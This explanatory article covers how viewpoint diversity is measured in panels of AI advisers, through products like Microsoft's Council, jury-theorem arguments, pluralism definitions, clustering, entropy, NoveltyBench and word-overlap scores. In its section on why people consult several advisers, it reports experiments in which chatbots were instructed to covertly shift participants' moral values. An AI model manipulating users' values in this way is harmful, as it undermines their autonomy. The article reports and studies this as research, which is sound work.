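# Measuring Viewpoint Diversity in Panels of AI Advisers

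## What viewpoint diversity in a panel of AI advisers means

A panel of AI advisers is a set of AI answers to the same question. Its viewpoint diversity is the degree to which those answers take different positions for different reasons, rather than state one position in different words. The topic draws on opinion polling, the mathematics of voting, and research into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

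Companies already sell such panels. In March 2026 Microsoft added a mode called Council to Researcher, its AI research assistant for office work. Council runs one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model on the same task and keeps both full reports (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). A third model then summarises where the two agree and where they diverge, including in framing. Microsoft tells users on its support page that they can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Perplexity, an AI search company, had launched a similar product a month earlier. Claude, GPT and Gemini each answer, and a fourth model synthesises their answers. Thomson Reuters, describing that launch, warned that research on such systems offers more lessons about the danger of agreement than about its power.

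Whether users should feel more confident when models agree depends on what the models have in common. Two models may agree because both are right, or because they learned from much of the same text.

### Why people consult several advisers

A single AI adviser can change the moral views of the person who consults it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences. Participants shifted towards the principle their chatbot followed, and two weeks later they still favoured it more than they had at the start. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment with 53 participants in which moral ratings shifted after short conversations with a chatbot instructed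 to change them. The participants did not notice the intent.

Both experiments used chatbots set up to push people in one direction, unlike ordinary assistants. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that live advice, from an AI or from another person, did not change what people did when their decisions had real stakes. The evidence that one adviser can change moral judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes conduct.

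Another reason to want diversity is accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every adviser is right more often than chance, and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out what the user of such a panel would see. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but in about 61% of cases at least two advisers are on each side. Visible disagreement is therefore not a sign that the panel has failed. Unanimity doesn't show that the panel is right either, because the user can't tell ten advisers who are all wrong from ten who are all right. When advisers share their errors, they can all be wrong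 more often than they would be if they erred independently.

The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. A contested moral question may not have one, or may have one that nobody can check. Counting votes then settles little, and the better reason to consult a panel is to hear positions and considerations that a single adviser would have left out.

Experiments suggest that people rely more on AI advice when its sources agree, whether or not agreement makes the advice more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from a single AI system that assessed photographs and written specifications separately. The researchers chose cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments matched. Participants still followed the advice more when shown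 that the assessments matched, while showing a mismatch had no effect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones brought no further improvement. Strong consensus led people to rely on the advice too much, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could consult two AIs. When one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time.

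All of these tasks had right answers, and it is unclear whether the effect carries over to questions of value. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues in which users did not treat agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability.

### Three ways to build a panel

The easiest panel to build consists of repeated samples from one model. A language model picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Every member of this panel has the same training, so the spread of answers reflects only what that model tends to produce.

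Persona prompting also uses one model, but the user tells it to answer as a described person or role, such as a finance minister or a farmer on a flood plain. This can produce positions that plain sampling seldom yields, but it depends on the user thinking of the right people and the model representing them accurately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) cautions that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a real survey respondent.

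A panel of separately trained models, like Council, looks the most independent. Tsuchiya and Baba expect models with different data and algorithms to have different strengths and biases, but Sasahara and colleagues note that models may share training data or lineage. The number of brand names on a panel does not show how independent its models are. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, took identical stances on every issue, and no other pair of models did.

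### An example: costs now for people centuries away

We can compare the measures using one question: how much should people alive today sacrifice for people who will live centuries from now? Suppose a survey finds that the public holds five positions on it.

- **A.** Pay a lot, but within a cap.
- **B.** Owe future people only a habitable world.
- **C.** Count future people equally with the living.
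- **D.** Put today's poor first.
- **E.** The communities that bear the cost should decide, not a calculation.

Suppose also that three panels, P, Q and R, give ten answers each. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Position | Share of the public | Panel P | Panel Q | Panel R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 25% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 15% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

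The ten answers in P are all worded differently, so a reader who skimmed them might well take them for a lively discussion.

### Levels at which answers differ

The answers in P differ in wording. "Spend generously up to a ceiling" and "accept heavy costs, provided there is a limit" are both versions of A. Answers A and C differ in stance, meaning the position taken on the disputed question. Two answers can also share a stance but give different reasons for it. One adviser may want a cap because nobody can predict what will help people in the year 2400, and another because parents owe more to their own children than to distant descendants. A viewpoint is a stance together with the main reason for it, so a careful reader might divide A into two viewpoints.

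Framing is what an answer takes the question to be about, including which considerations count and which never come up. Positions A to D all treat the question as one of weighing some people's interests against others'. E treats it as a question about who has the authority to decide. Advisers could argue over A, B, C and D at length without anyone raising the question of authority. E is missing from every answer in P, Q and R, so it is a shared blind spot of each panel. A shared blind spot is a position or consideration that every member misses, or an error that every member makes.

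Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes something like this in real systems. It compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in several high-stakes scenarios with the advice its writer thought an AI ought to give. The three systems often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as posed, where the writer wanted them to check whether the person should consult more people or consider more options. The comparison was informal and the standard was one writer's own. Still, a user who compared those three answers would have found no suggestion in any of them that the question might need changing.

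Emphasis lies somewhere between reasons and framing. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) compared answers from eight models on 28 contested topics with a prepared list of arguments for and against. One answer about abolishing capital punishment raised arguments on both sides, but it mentioned the arguments for abolition only to dismiss them. That answer would pass a check for whether both sides appear. Across the topics, all eight models gave more space to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, so a panel of all eight would present both sides with the same tilt each time. The method measures emphasis only among the arguments on the list, so its scores can't show when a consideration is missing from both the list and the answers.

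Researchers have no settled vocabulary for these levels. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) collected 227 papers and found 15 concepts in use, including stance, sentiment, argument and frame. They rated each concept on four properties, such as how much of a text it spans, and grouped the concepts by their ratings. Stances, media frames and arguments fell into three different groups. Daffara, Padó and Ceron did all the rating themselves and agreed poorly on two of the four properties, so the exact grouping deserves only modest weight. Even so, a tool that detects stance may give its user no information about arguments or frames.

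### Four questions about a panel

People who call a panel diverse may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

1. How much do the answers vary?
2. Do they match the spread of human opinion?
3. Do they cover the reasonable positions?
4. Do the advisers fail independently?

Measuring variation requires only the answers. The result depends heavily on the level of comparison, since P's answers vary a good deal in wording but not at all in stance. A panel can also easily vary without benefiting the user. It could give ten different stances, half of which no thoughtful person holds, and it would vary more than R.

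Checking whether a panel matches human opinion requires a reference set, which is the set of human answers or positions the panel is compared with. Here the user needs a survey of a named population. R follows the public's shares fairly closely but leaves out E, which one person in ten holds. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a hypothetical group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers. A system that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time gets the proportions nearly right but omits the third view. They add that matching how often people choose an answer does not show that the system has recovered their reasons for choosing it.

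Coverage is the share of the reference set that at least one answer represents. A panel can also have full coverage but match the reference set poorly. For example, a panel with one answer for each of A, B, C, D and E covers every view, but it gives E the same weight as A, although four times as many people hold A. A user who took the panel for an opinion poll would be badly misled. It is hard to get the same coverage from a single long answer. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's tests, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average, even when allowed 1,000 words.

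Independent failure concerns mistakes, so testing it requires questions with known answers. Suppose the members of R disagree over A, B, C and D but all rely on the same wrong figure for the cost of sea walls. The panel varies in stance, but its members have failed together. Conversely, ten advisers whose factual mistakes are unrelated might all favour A. Their agreement about the cost of sea walls would be good evidence of that cost, but it would not show that B to E should be ignored.

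### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Much of the research on human disagreement and AI uses definitions from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposal for how AI systems might represent people with different values. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The Overton window of a question x is the set of all its reasonable answers, W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}, where y is an answer and R is the set of reasonable question-and-answer pairs. They adapted the term from political science, where it means the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

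- **Overton pluralism.** A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer in the window. A single response qualifies if it synthesises the whole set.
- **Steerable pluralism.** A model is steerably pluralistic if, when a user specifies a perspective or value, its response faithfully reflects that perspective or value.
- **Distributional pluralism.** A model is distributionally pluralistic, relative to a population, if it is as likely to give any particular answer as that population is.

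Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton test checks whether the answers include expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. For a steerable test, one tells the model to prioritise people with limited mobility and checks whether it does so coherently. For a distributional test, one compares how often the model gives each answer with how often residents do.

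Overton pluralism fits a panel because it is already defined for a set of responses. It corresponds to the question about coverage. Sorensen and colleagues suggest sampling a model several times to simulate an Overton window. They define distributional pluralism for one model's probabilities, which repeated samples can estimate. In a panel of separate models, the share of members giving each answer replaces those probabilities. Steerability is a property of a single model. It matters for a panel of personas, which is only as good as the model's ability to speak for the people described, but a finished set of answers is not enough to measure it. None of the three definitions addresses whether advisers make the same mistakes.

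Each definition has its difficulties. For Overton pluralism, somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and a loose decision leads to false balance, where weak positions are presented as equal to strong ones. In the example, E belongs in the window if 10% of the public counts as a significant share, and a stricter threshold would remove both D and E. Distributional pluralism needs a target population, and it is hard to say whose opinions a general-purpose chatbot should match. Steering a model by broad labels can produce stereotypes. Research on the three definitions is also uneven. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism and the human group involved, which produced 38 entries because some papers covered several combinations. Only 4 of the 38 concerned Overton pluralism, the definition that fits a panel best, compared with 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional.

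### Embeddings, cosine similarity, clustering and entropy

Most measures of a panel rely on a few mathematical ideas. One is the embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with many dimensions.

Cosine similarity compares two arrows u and v by the angle between them:

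cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. A high value means that the embedding model represents the two texts similarly, possibly because they discuss the same subject. An answer defending C and an answer attacking it share most of their vocabulary, so the pair could get a high value.

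Clustering sorts items into groups by their distances from one another. In the version that Daffara and colleagues used, every item starts as its own group. The procedure then repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one member from each. It would eventually merge everything into one group, so the analyst has to choose where to stop. That choice can determine whether the two kinds of A described earlier count as one viewpoint or two.

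Once the answers are grouped, entropy measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in units called bits. It represents how uncertain someone would be about the viewpoint of an answer drawn at random from the panel. The entropy is 0 when every answer falls in one group. Two equal groups give 1 bit, four equal groups give 2, and a nine-to-one split gives about 0.47. The formula uses only the shares, not the positions they belong to, so a panel that split seven to three between C and E would have the same entropy as Q.

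## Choosing questions, sorting answers into viewpoints and counting them

The table for panels P, Q and R started with viewpoints already counted. In a real measurement, someone first has to choose the question, collect the answers and decide which ones express the same viewpoint. Each step can affect the score, sometimes enough to change which of two panels looks more varied.

### Choosing the questions

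A question is useful here only if it has several defensible answers. If ten advisers all say that Paris is the capital of France, their agreement doesn't show how widely their views range on other matters. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested how personas and group discussion change the variety of opinions in seven language models' answers. Yao drew 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Yao kept English questions that had several reasonable answers, invited a value judgement and needed no outside reading, then balanced the topics by hand.

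Some awkward questions remained, including one that asks what is wrong with capitalism and requests in-depth reasons why it is inefficient and harmful. Advisers who comply can differ in their reasons but not in their stance, so almost any panel would look one-sided. Before using a question, an analyst can try to write two opposing answers that both do what it asks. If that is impossible, the question can only test how varied the arguments are.

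Other researchers have also had trouble finding suitable questions. For *NOVELTYBENCH*, a test of how varied a model's answers are, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to pick prompts with many valid answers. Its choices agreed with human labels on 85 of 100 prompts. The team also wrote 100 prompts of their own. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, later dropped four of those 100 because they did not have several correct answers.

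### Collecting the answers

Every adviser should get the same prompt, because small changes in wording can alter how varied the answers are and how the models rank. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the best single model scored 18.5% on a combined measure of variety and quality when asked for one random answer, 19.7% when asked for two different answers, and 23.8% when asked for every answer it could think of. They also chose, for each question, the model that had done best when listing every answer, and asked it for one answer at a time. The models chosen this way scored 14.7%, less than the best single model scored with the same prompt.

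A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely next word. *G2* (2025) reports that raising the temperature to 1.3 added 0.61 distinct answers on NoveltyBench but lowered the quality score by 0.28. In Yao's tests, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 barely changed the spread of opinions. These results don't conflict, because the experiments used different measures and temperature ranges. An analyst should hold the temperature fixed and report it, along with the exact model version and the date.

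A small sample of answers can miss views that a model gives fairly often. Suppose a model gives position D (put today's poor first) one time in ten. Ten independent samples would miss D about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. It takes 29 samples to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Advisers should also answer without seeing one another's answers. If they agree after reading each other, the user can't tell whether they reached the same view independently or copied it. Yao compared personas who answered separately with personas who discussed each question over three rounds, with no instruction to agree or disagree. Giving the personas full biographies raised the number of opinion categories by 46% when they answered separately, but by only 15% in discussion. The separate answers came from 20 personas and the discussions from five, which may explain part of the gap. Discussion does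 not always reduce variety, since the average distance between opinions was greater in discussion than in separate answers. Anyone who wants a discussion can save each adviser's independent answer before it starts.

Refusals need to be recorded separately. If three out of ten advisers decline to answer and a report gives only the shares of the remaining seven, readers can't tell how often advisers refused. Evasive answers can also go unrecorded. Yao's procedure discards remarks such as "It's complex", so an adviser who offers nothing firmer adds nothing to the count. Benchmarks may also understate how often models refuse. Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that a safety filter flagged as inappropriate, and these are presumably among the prompts that models refuse most often.

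### Deciding whether two answers differ

Analysts can sort answers in several ways, each with its own typical errors.

| Method | Treats two answers as the same when | Splits wrongly when | Merges wrongly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic opinions and clustering | the opinions in them have similar embeddings | one opinion appears in very different vocabulary | opposed opinions share a subject and vocabulary |
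| Entailment test | each answer implies the other | one answer adds a minor detail | the analyst accepts implication in one direction, so a vague answer absorbs specific ones |
| Trained classifier | the pair resembles pairs that people marked as equivalent | a new example looks like a new answer | the difference is of a kind that was rare in its training pairs |
| Language-model labeller | a prompted model judges that they share a viewpoint | style and examples differ | the answers share a side but not a reason |
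| Human sorting | readers put them in the same pile | readers give weight to small differences | readers miss a distinction that matters to those who hold the views |

An atomic opinion is one self-contained claim of judgement or value taken from a longer answer. "Cap the spending, because nobody can predict what people in 2400 will need" contains two such claims, that spending should have a cap and that future needs are unpredictable. Yao had a DeepSeek model extract these claims, then checked 398 of them by hand and accepted 98.2%. The check shows that nearly all the extracted claims were genuine, but not how many the model missed. A second model, from Moonshot, extracted noticeably different claims from the same answers, with an average overlap of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, ranking 20 experimental conditions by variety gave almost the same order with either set of claims. Extraction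 therefore looks more trustworthy for comparing panels than for counting the opinions in one panel.

Extraction has two further drawbacks for a study of viewpoints. It separates a stance from the reason for it, although a viewpoint consists of both. Yao's instructions also leave out plain factual statements. If every member of panel R relied on the same wrong figure for the cost of sea walls, extraction would remove that figure before anyone compared the answers.

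Clustering then needs a stopping threshold, which Yao set at a cosine similarity of 0.65. In one set of DeepSeek answers, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 increased the average number of clusters per question from 61 to 183. Changing the threshold could also reverse a comparison. At 0.60, answers from personas with a stated occupation formed more clusters than answers from the plain assistant (89 against 85), but at 0.65 they formed fewer (107 against 114). A claim that one panel is more varied than another should therefore hold at several thresholds.

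Entailment tests avoid the problem of shared vocabulary, because "spend more" doesn't imply "spend less" however many words they share. But they are sensitive to detail. "Spend heavily, up to 2% of national income" implies "spend heavily, within a limit", but the second does not imply the first. A test that requires implication in both directions would put these two answers in separate groups, although both belong to position A.

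A trained classifier learns from human judgements of what counts as a difference. Zhang and colleagues treated two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and otherwise called them functionally equivalent. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, used 1,000 to train a small language model called DeBERTa, and kept 100 to test it. Its accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to an appendix. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed matches and has a maximum of 1, was 0.811 in both places. When Liu and colleagues tried the same classifier on 100 pairs from another collection, accuracy was 88% and F1 was 0.735.

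Errors on pairs can add up to larger errors in a count. Zhang and colleagues compared each new answer with one member of every existing group and put it in the first group that matched. Suppose the classifier gets 21% of both matching and non-matching pairs wrong, and its errors are independent. If there are three existing groups, an answer that belongs in none of them has a 49% chance (0.79³) of starting its own group. Real errors will be less regular, but the accuracy of the count could be much lower than 79%.

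### How well models and people count viewpoints

Language models are a tempting choice for sorting answers because they need no training data and can explain their labels. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can tell how many opinions a text contains. The researchers started with 762 short opinions for and against 100 claims on Kialo, a website where users arrange debates into trees of arguments. For each opinion, they found five related Reddit comments and had GPT-4o rewrite the opinion in the style of each, producing 3,810 arguments of about 100 words each. Annotators checked 100 of the rewrites and rated their faithfulness to the original opinions 4.92 out of 5 on average.

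The researchers then joined several rewrites into one passage and asked how many distinct opinions it contained. They knew the answer because they knew which original each rewrite came from. One passage about schools and mental health had eight parts but only four opinions. In four parts, the opinion was that schools harm pupils by enforcing conformity, and in two it was that schools can spot children in distress. Of the remaining two parts, one was about academic pressure and the other about bullying.

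| | Exact count | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 |

The models tended to count too many opinions. On the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of their answers were too high, 24.6% were too low and the rest were invalid. Nie and colleagues think that the models mistook differences in wording and style for differences of opinion. Those percentages describe only the hardest passages, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may count better. Still, panel P consists of ten differently worded versions of position A, the kind of input that led the models to overcount. An analyst who asked one of these models to count its viewpoints could easily get three or four.

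People did better on exact counts but were still right less than half the time, and two models came closer to the correct number on average. Part of the difficulty may be that the answer key depends on how Kialo's users separated opinions. They listed "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as two, and a reader who counted them as one would get a different number without having misread anything.

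Both people and models did much better in another task, which gave them a list to work from. They saw one rewritten argument and all the original opinions on its topic, and had to find its source. People chose correctly 90.6% of the time and the best model 85.4%. That model picked an opinion on the correct side of the debate 95% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly, but it is probably safer to give a labeller defined categories than to ask it for a total.

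The drawback is that a list can hide viewpoints it leaves out. If the list stopped at D, a labeller might force an answer that supports E (let the affected communities decide) into one of the other four categories. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option, and someone has to read the answers put there. Researchers can draft the categories from a sample of answers, have two people sort another sample separately, and use a model for the rest only if its labels match theirs about as well as the two people's labels match each other. Researchers can also form groups from people's votes on statements, without comparing the texts.

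### The count and the effective number

The simplest score is the number of viewpoints that appear at least once. It gives a viewpoint with one supporter as much weight as a viewpoint with nine. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally common viewpoints that would have the same entropy as the observed mix:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The shares pᵢ are the same as in the entropy formula, and ln is the natural logarithm. With entropy H in bits, the same quantity is 2ᴴ. Panel Q has shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the sum is 0.611, and exp(0.611) = 1.84.

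| | Count | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel P | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Panel Q | 2 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| Panel R | 4 | 1.85 | 3.60 |
| The public | 5 | 2.10 | 4.30 |

Q is a little less varied than a panel split evenly between two viewpoints, and R is a little less varied than one split evenly among four. The Vendi score extends this idea by using degrees of similarity between answers, so nobody has to sort them into groups first.

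A panel's effective number is only as good as the sorting of its answers into viewpoints, and two panels can be compared only if the same sorting rule is applied to both. Suppose P's ten answers give two different reasons for a cap, five answers each, and the analyst counts each reason as a separate viewpoint. P's effective number rises from 1.00 to 2.00, which is higher than Q's 1.84. But the analyst must also divide Q's seven A answers by reason. If those split four to three, Q's effective number rises to 2.97, which is still higher than P's.

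The sets of answers being compared also need to be the same size. A larger set will usually contain more viewpoints because a rare one has more chances to appear. In Yao's DeepSeek data, the plain assistant produced 114 clusters and the personas with occupations produced 107. Yao then drew random subsets so that every condition had the same number of opinions, repeated the draw 30 times and averaged the results. With equal numbers of opinions, the personas had more clusters, about 80 compared with about 60 for the plain assistant. Ecologists call this procedure rarefaction and use it to compare species counts from surveys of different sizes.

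The same correction works on small panels. Five answers drawn at random from R's ten would contain 3.17 positions on average, so a five-member panel with three positions is about as varied as R, even though R's raw count is four. If refusals leave one panel with seven usable answers, the analyst should cut the others to seven as well. The effective number also tends to rise with the number of answers, though usually less steeply than the raw count, so it needs the same correction.

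### NoveltyBench

Several benchmarks count distinct answers to open-ended requests. NoveltyBench, the one later studies have used most directly, has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many valid answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing (a riddle) and subjective questions (the best car to get in 2023). The other 1,000 came from WildChat.

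They took ten independent samples per prompt from each of 20 models, at a temperature of 1, and sorted the samples with their classifier. The distinct score is the number of groups among k samples, where cᵢ is the group of sample i:

distinctₖ = |{c₁, c₂, …, cₖ}|

A model could raise this score by producing ten different pieces of nonsense, so a second score takes quality into account:

utilityₖ = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

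Here nᵢ is 1 if sample i belongs to a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A reward model, a system trained to predict which answers people prefer, rates the sample's quality, uᵢ, from 1 to 10. The patience p is the chance that a user asks for another answer after reading one, and the researchers set it to 0.8. Later answers count for less because fewer users would reach them.

If every answer in the example panels had a quality of 8, P would get a utility of 1.79, because only its first answer is new. Ten distinct answers would get 8. Q would get 3.23 if its first B answer came second, but 2.17 if it came eighth. This dependence on order makes sense for a user who reads one answer at a time, but less sense for a panel whose answers all appear together.

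| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
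| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones, though not always. The largest Llama gave more varied answers than the 70-billion-parameter version, as did GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini. The smallest Llama had the most distinct answers of all, but its utility was low because many of them were poor.

To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked about the best car, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample answers. Overall, the eight people gave more varied answers than most of the leading models. They all worked or studied at one university, so the researchers treat this as a low estimate of how varied people's answers would be in general.

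When the researchers showed three leading models their own earlier answers and asked for a different one, all three roughly matched the human variety. Rewording the prompt or asking for novelty in general terms helped only a little. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) describes another method that also works through the context given to the model, which raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28%. A low score therefore reflects what a model tends to say when asked repeatedly in the same way, rather than the full range of what it can say.

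Newer results make the link with size look weaker. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) lists NoveltyBench utility scores of 3.89 for Qwen3-235B, 3.24 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.26 for Gemma 3 27B, the smallest of the three. Across the models with both scores, utility correlated at −0.32 with a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so more capable models did slightly worse on average.

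### Diversity coverage

Liu and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores the order of the answers. Diversity coverage adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach:

diversity coverage = (sum of quality over distinct answers) / (number of answers × maximum quality)

With ten answers of quality 8 out of 10, P would score 8%, Q 16% and R 32%. When a question has a known and finite set of correct answers, the measure gives the share of them that the model found, provided the model gave at least as many answers as the set contains. Open-ended questions have no such set, so a high score on them does not show that a model covered the reasonable positions, despite the measure's name.

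The researchers compared 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 50 answers per question. They called a model dominant on a question if it scored at least 5% higher than every other. No model was dominant on 30% of the WildChat prompts, and more than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of prompts. The best single model averaged 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each prompt after seeing all the scores gave 33.0%. Some of that gain must be luck, because the highest of 18 noisy scores tends to be too high.

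A better test is to pick the model in advance. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small neural network that reads a prompt and predicts which model will do best on it. It reached 26.3%, or 26.7% when it chose two models and took half the answers from each. The differences between models are therefore partly predictable, but the router missed most of the apparent gain from perfect choice. On the prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote, the version that chose one model did not significantly beat the best single model used for every prompt.

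They also tested closed models from early 2026 on the same held-out prompts.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.9 | 3.9 | 23.4% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |

The closed models gave better but more repetitive answers, and none of them was best on every prompt. OLMo 2, a very small model, came first because its many mediocre answers added up to more than a smaller number of good ones. Someone making a moral decision might well prefer fewer, better answers.

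### What creative variety says about moral viewpoints

An average score over all of NoveltyBench's prompts is a poor guide to how much a model's views vary on moral questions. A model that can suggest many names for a horse may still give only one view of what we owe future people. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) notes that the benchmark's prompts are deliberately simple and often lead to short answers with little room for variation. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the prompts include subjective rankings and opinions, but also requests such as shopping advice.

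The test for a new answer is also different. Under functional equivalence, a second defence of position A could count as distinct because it explains the case for a cap more clearly, even if its stance and main reason are the same. Quality is also hard to score, because a reward model trained on people's preferences might give a defensible but unpopular position a lower score, which would reduce the utility score of a panel that included it.

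Variety in one task need not carry over to another. Schapiro and colleagues asked models to name ten words as different from one another as possible, and scores barely correlated with NoveltyBench utility (0.06 across 27 models). GPT-5.4 scored highest of 55 models on the word task, yet it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1. The words within each list differed widely, but the lists resembled one another. A model could treat a moral question the same way, setting out the same four positions every time, so that each answer looked broad but asking again added no new viewpoints.

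Yao's study is closer to what a moral panel needs because it used contested questions and counted opinions. Yao warns that even these measures could give high scores to implausible or off-topic opinions. The scores rise with any difference, so someone still has to read the groups and judge whether each is a position a thoughtful person could hold.

It is also unclear how much variety a single adviser should show. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep giving the same answer, while a crowd would name many. A low distinct score is a serious fault in a panel made by sampling one model ten times, but a panel of ten separate models could contain ten viewpoints even if each model never changed its answer.

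## Scoring variation in wording and meaning

To count viewpoints, an analyst needs a sorting rule and somebody to check it. Many studies skip the sorting and compute a diversity score directly from the texts, because a program can do that for thousands of answers. Some scores are based on repeated words and phrases, and others on comparisons of embeddings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports four such scores side by side for sets of 16 outputs. Readers need to know what raises such a score to judge a claim about a panel that relies on it.

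### Scores that compare words

One adviser might answer "Spend more on the future". "Spend less on the future" reverses that answer, and "Devote greater resources to posterity" restates it in new words. A score that measured differences in viewpoint would rate the reversal as more different from the original than the restatement is.

Distinct-n counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

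distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

The original and its reversal contain ten words in total, six of them distinct, so their distinct-1 score is 0.6. The original and its restatement share no words, so their score is 1.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts, and takes a geometric mean over several values of n. Self-BLEU treats each answer in turn as the text and all the others as references, then averages. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives it as

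self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

A high self-BLEU means the answers repeat one another's wording. The original and its reversal share four of their five words and two of their four word pairs. If we count only single words and pairs, their self-BLEU is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. The original and its restatement have a self-BLEU of 0.

| Compared with "Spend more on the future" | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU | Positions in the pair |
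|---|---|---|---|
| Spend less on the future | 0.6 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Devote greater resources to posterity | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Both scores get the comparison backwards.

The compression ratio is the size of the combined answers divided by their size after compression with software such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short pointers. If ten answers take up 6,000 bytes and compress to 2,400, the ratio is 2.5. A higher ratio means more repetition. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used it to score the variety of a model's arguments about a value. Because the software detects only repeated strings, ten different wordings of one argument would look varied.

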